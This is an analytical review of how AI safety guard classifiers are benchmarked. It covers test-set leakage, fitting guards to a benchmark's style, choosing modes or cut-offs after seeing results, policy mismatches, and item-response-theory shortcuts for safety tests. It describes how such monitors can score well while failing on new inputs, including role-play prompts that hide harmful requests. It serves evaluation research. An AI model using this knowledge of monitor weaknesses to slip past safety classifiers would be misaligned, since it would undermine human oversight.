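Aegis 2.0, WildGuard and ToxicChat all include training splits. A guard trained on one of these learns the dataset's labelling rules and style, which helps on the matching test split even if no test items appear in the training data. Papers commonly and openly train guards this way. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains a separate version of its guard on each of the three datasets and reports results on their test sets.

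The Qwen comparison shows the size of the advantage a guard has on its own developers' benchmark. WildGuard, which was trained on the WildGuard dataset's training split, leads NemoGuard by 7.3 points on WildGuardTest but trails it by 6.1 on Aegis 2.0, which comes from NemoGuard's team.

In a better controlled experiment, Pham and colleagues added training data for UniGuard based on the training split of PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether an AI agent broke a written policy. UniGuard's F1 rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on that benchmark's test split, but by only 0.1 and 0.4 points on two other benchmarks.

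But such training doesn't always help. UniGuard's main training data came from 1,000 cases in WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and its scores on those datasets' test splits barely changed. A thousand cases may be too few to matter, or Qwen3Guard may already have learned from the same datasets.

### Test items in the training data

Leaked test data can produce record scores, as the Waseem and Hovy results showed. The clearest case among guards is in *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), which describes a small Polish safety classifier. The team compared the classifier's training data with six public benchmarks and found 899 of the 900 test items from one of them, PL-Guard, because they had added its test split as an ordinary data source. The classifier detected unsafe text in PL-Guard with an F1 of 0.997 and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe text. On four other benchmarks,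 with overlapping items removed, its F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. Those benchmarks may also be harder, so the gap may overstate the effect of memorisation, but the team was right to exclude PL-Guard from its results.

Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts and 3.2% of the ToxicChat prompts overlapped with the training data for their guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. At least ten of the 14 guards in their main comparison still scored higher than it did on Aegis 2.0 prompts. A newer NVIDIA guard, whose training data also overlapped with the test, had the highest score, 0.87. Four guards scored 0.86, so there would be no clear winner even without the overlap.

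These checks miss a lot. Górski and colleagues looked only for identical text, so they would miss paraphrases, and Oblakov and colleagues' check could not match a prompt with its translation. Outsiders can't run such checks on many leading guards. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data for several, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, as in-house.

There is only indirect evidence on whether guards saw benchmark test data during pretraining. Guards usually start from general language models trained on web text, which could include public test sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that scores fell on newly written prompts, which could mean contamination or harder prompts.

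### Synthetic prompts in the style of the test

A developer can also fit a guard to a benchmark by generating training examples that resemble it. Górski and colleagues did this openly for Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts. They noticed that its prompts are commands, such as "Write how...", while most of their training data was statements, so they created 812 prompts in the benchmark's style, most of them with a language model. Removing all the synthetic data from training lowered macro F1 on Gadzi Język from 0.63 to 0.47. None of the 520 test prompts appeared in the training data, so a check for copied text would not detect this kind of fitting.

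The higher score is inflated if the gain does not carry over to other tests. Górski and colleagues tested their guard on a Polish translation of WildGuardTest, in which some prompts hide a harmful request in a role-play or fictional story. Their guard's F1 was 1.9 points lower on these prompts than on plain ones, while the F1 of Sójka, a rival Polish guard, was 8.7 points lower. This suggests that the synthetic prompts taught the guard something general, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two drops just includes zero. A more direct check would be to compare, on this test, versions of the guard trained with and without the synthetic prompts.

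There is no evidence that Qwen3Guard's developers imitated the benchmarks. They generated prompts from keywords and from example prompts for each category of their policy, but they don't say where the examples came from. GPT-4 wrote many of WildGuardTest's harmful prompts, so training prompts that GPT-4 also wrote may resemble them by accident.

### Picking the cut-off or the benchmarks afterwards

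Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 on the seven prompt tests, three points above PolyGuard, the next best guard. Its developers state under the table that this average uses the better of its two modes, strict or loose, on each test. With a single mode used throughout, Qwen3Guard falls below PolyGuard's 87.0, averaging 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode.

An operator that knows its own policy could choose the mode to match, but it would have to choose before seeing the correct answers, and the rival guards offered no choice of mode. On replies, Qwen3Guard leads in both modes, averaging 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, against 79.9 for WildGuard. One of the seven tests is the Qwen team's own, and without it the lead shrinks to 2.2 points in strict mode and 0.9 in loose.

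Other papers treat the controversial label differently. *PGuard* (2026) counts it as unsafe, while Górski and colleagues' main comparison counts it as safe.

When Górski and colleagues compared their classifier with Sójka on Gadzi Język, the ranking in macro F1 reversed once both systems got the same tuning. Their classifier first scored 0.707 with cut-offs chosen on Gadzi Język itself, against 0.619 for Sójka at its default cut-off. They then tuned both systems on one part of the test and scored them on the rest. Sójka led by 0.782 to 0.712, though the test is too small to show which is better. Their classifier kept a lead of 2.6 points in micro F1, which pools all the labels, but this is weak evidence of quality because 505 of the 520 prompts are labelled "crime". A program that flags every prompt as crime and nothing else has a micro F1 of 0.910, higher than Sójka's 0.903.

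The choice of benchmarks can also change how guards rank. NemoGuard averages 3.5 points more than Llama Guard 3 on Qwen's seven prompt tests, but 1.5 points less on the five that *GLiGuard* uses. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third of 35 guards on all 19 groups of tests in its developers' comparison, but fifth without the three groups that they wrote. Nothing suggests that either team picked its benchmarks to get a particular ranking, but a team could easily do so.

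Oblakov and colleagues also used Aegis 2.0 while deciding which versions of their guard to keep, and did not record how often. However, they set aside a further test in Russian and ran it only once, on the finished guard. The guard wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two sets used in development. The new replies were mostly role-play, so distribution shift may explain much of the increase.

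### Different policies or poor generalisation?

A guard can score badly on a new test because it fails to recognise harm, or because its developers and the test's builders disagree about what counts as harm. Changing the guard's cut-off for flagging an item helps to separate these causes. If the guard ranks the items well but its cut-off is too high or too low, a different cut-off will improve its score.

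Qwen's developers trained a version with four billion parameters with and without the controversial label. With the label, F1 in loose mode rose from 71.1 to 80.9 on ToxicChat and from 70.2 to 80.2 on the OpenAI set. On the first version of Aegis, which has stricter labels, strict mode scored 90.9 and loose mode scored 75.3. Many apparent errors on these tests are therefore disagreements over borderline prompts.

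Changing a classifier's cut-off can't fix all of its errors. Górski and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on BAN-PL, a set of Polish social media posts labelled by whether moderators removed them. Counting the posts it rated controversial as unsafe raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.62, but also raised the share of permitted posts it wrongly flagged from 8% to 47%. Sójka, another classifier, had an F1 of 0.75 and wrongly flagged only 23%, so the cut-off doesn't fully explain Qwen3Guard's errors on BAN-PL.

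Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, started instead from written policies. (Their dataset is unrelated to the PolyGuard model above.) They collected more than 150 policy documents from companies, regulators and professional bodies and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote examples that break each rule, and a further step turned these into harmless examples on the same topic. The dataset has more than 100,000 examples in eight domains. The table shows four of the 19 guards they tested.

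| F1 | Social media messages | EU data protection law | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

Llama Guard 4 did better than version 2 on social media but caught only 3% of the data protection violations. The low rate may reflect a difference in policy, since a guard built to stop violence and abuse need not enforce rules on personal data. OpenAI's older text moderation service scored zero on finance, law and code, probably for the same reason.

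WildGuard's 66.4 on data protection looks more like a failure to tell harmful from harmless examples. It caught 90% of the violations. If half the examples are harmless, it also flagged about 81% of those, and a program that flagged everything would score 66.7.

Pham and colleagues changed the type of input instead. ATBench contains records of AI agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench pairs such records with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with a written policy.

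| F1 | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | UniGuard 0.6B | Best specialised guard | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 9.8 | 66.4 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 64.8 | 87.6 | 81.8 |
| DynaBench | 56.7 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 76.9 |

UniGuard and Qwen3Guard score within about a point of each other on the standard tests but differ by 18 to 61 points on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. The gap on ATBench is mostly due to poor generalisation to a new format. PolicyGuardBench counts an agent's actions as unsafe only if they break the supplied policy, so a guard trained to apply its own fixed policy uses different criteria from the benchmark.

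The gains may also be smaller than they look. If half the items in a test are unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7, about what UniGuard scores on the first two benchmarks. When UniGuard could defer its least confident verdicts to a reviewer, it judged 73% of ATBench and scored an F1 of 75.0 on that part. This suggests it can tell some safe and unsafe records apart, but precision and recall would be better evidence.

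### How many items a safety test needs

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, asked how much of a safety benchmark is redundant. They studied the answers of chatbots and other language models, not guards' classifications, but two of their six benchmarks, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are also used to test guards.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ, and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the item separates safer from less safe models. The probability of a safe answer is

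P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model with θ = 0 answers an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 safely 12% of the time, and a model with θ = 2 does so 88% of the time. The quantity *a*²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe answer, measures how much an item reveals about a model. For this item, it is 1 for a model with θ = 1 and only 0.07 for a model with θ = 3, which almost always answers safely.

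Spagliardi and colleagues estimated these values from one group of models. Then, for each of ten other models, a program repeatedly chose the most informative next item, given that model's answers so far. They compared the resulting ranking with the full benchmark's ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order.

| Benchmark | Items | Items needed for a correlation of 0.90 | Correlation with the same number of random items |
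|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Random selection did better than the method on the sixth benchmark, SafetyBench. About 556 random items were enough to reach a correlation of 0.90, which the method had not reached after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues also built short fixed lists of items that work for every model. Where these lists reached the same correlation, they cut the number of items by 80% to 99.8%.

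Most items are redundant for this purpose because nearly all models answer them in the same way. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models answered safely more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues say their method can still separate such models, and give scores of 0.957 and 0.999 as an example. On 1,000 items, those scores mean 43 unsafe answers and one, a difference that is obvious without a statistical model of the items. If one model gave one unsafe answer and another gave two, there would be too little evidence for any formula to separate them.

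A correlation of 0.90 is also a modest target, because ten models that differ widely in safety are easy to rank roughly. Six items can do that without telling two good models apart. Guard developers have the harder task of comparing similar models, since the leaders on Aegis 2.0 are less than a point apart on 1,964 prompts. Dropping items that every guard gets right would save computing time without changing the ranking, but telling the guards apart would take more of the items on which they disagree. A short public list would also be easier to overfit.
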